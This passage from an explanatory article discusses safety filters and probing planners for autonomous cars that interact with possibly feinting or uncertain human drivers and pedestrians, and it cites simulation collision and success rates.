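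A filter that plans for feints can do better than one that assumes each action is sincere. In one of Hu and colleagues' simulations, the person kept switching between movements typical of a pedestrian and of a Segway rider to hide which they were. The car turned left, which led the person to make a movement that revealed they were a pedestrian, and then passed safely in front of them.

A also doesn't have to infer everything, because some signals are commitments. Suppose A needs two and a half seconds to clear the narrow stretch, and B has come to a full stop 15 metres beyond the far end. Even at full acceleration, B covers only 9.4 metres in that time, so A can go with the worst-case guarantee intact, whatever B's reason for stopping. If B is still rolling at more than 2.25 metres per second, it could reach the narrow stretch before A clears it, and A is relying on inference again. Safe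 methods for exploiting poker opponents follow a similar principle, risking only what the opponent has already given away.

Few drivers would pretend to cooperate in order to crash, but a distracted driver can slow down and then speed up in the same way, because they paused to read a message.

### How much of the guarantee is left

A narrower set gives less protection when the opponent acts outside it. The larger version of the pedestrian test included an opponent trained to cause collisions. When that opponent ignored the threshold, the Deception Game filter failed in 36.4 percent of runs, compared with 8.1 percent for the worst-case filter. With simulated people who were simply walking somewhere, the Deception Game filter failed in 0.5 percent of runs and the worst-case filter in 5.2 percent.

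The full guarantee was already conditional, and a car that maintains it hardly moves. When Tian and colleagues replayed 200 recorded encounters between human drivers, the drivers entered states that even a filter with limits fitted to their own movements classed as unsafe. A designer who gives up the full set replaces an assumption that is almost always true with one that sometimes fails. But the designer can measure how often the second assumption fails, as in Hu's 475 runs out of 20,000, and set the threshold accordingly.

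### Two cars that both wait for evidence

If A and B run the same cautious software, each may wait until the other's intention is clear. It is also possible that both slow because they are unsure, and each treats the other's slowing as an offer to give way. After two slowdowns, each puts the chance of the other going at 5.9 percent, so both go. The likelihoods behind that estimate came from drivers who slow because they mean to wait, so they are wrong for a car that slows because it is uncertain.

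Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, address the first problem with a planner that moves to learn. Like Sadigh's probing car, it gets a reward for reducing its uncertainty about the other driver, but it also keeps a larger safety margin while that uncertainty is high. As its uncertainty falls, the reward for probing and the extra margin both shrink, so the planner shifts from probing to driving without a separate rule for when to switch.

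In 500 simulated merges, the method succeeded in 94.6 percent and collided in 1.2 percent. The best competing method succeeded in 92.6 percent and collided in 1.4 percent, which amounts to one more collision. A separate comparison with a version that kept its safety margin fixed is more informative. The fixed margin led to fewer collisions (0.5 percent against 0.9), but the car took longer on average (7.9 seconds against 5.6) and succeeded less often (86.7 percent of runs against 92.9).

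All of these tests paired one automated car with one simulated human. Wang and colleagues assume the human's character stays fixed during the encounter. Another car with the same planner doesn't fit that assumption, because its behaviour changes as it learns about A. If both cars probe at once, they creep forward together and still need something like a random delay to separate them. Until they have separated, A would do better to treat B's slowing as weak evidence, with likelihoods closer to 50 and 50 than to 80 and 20.
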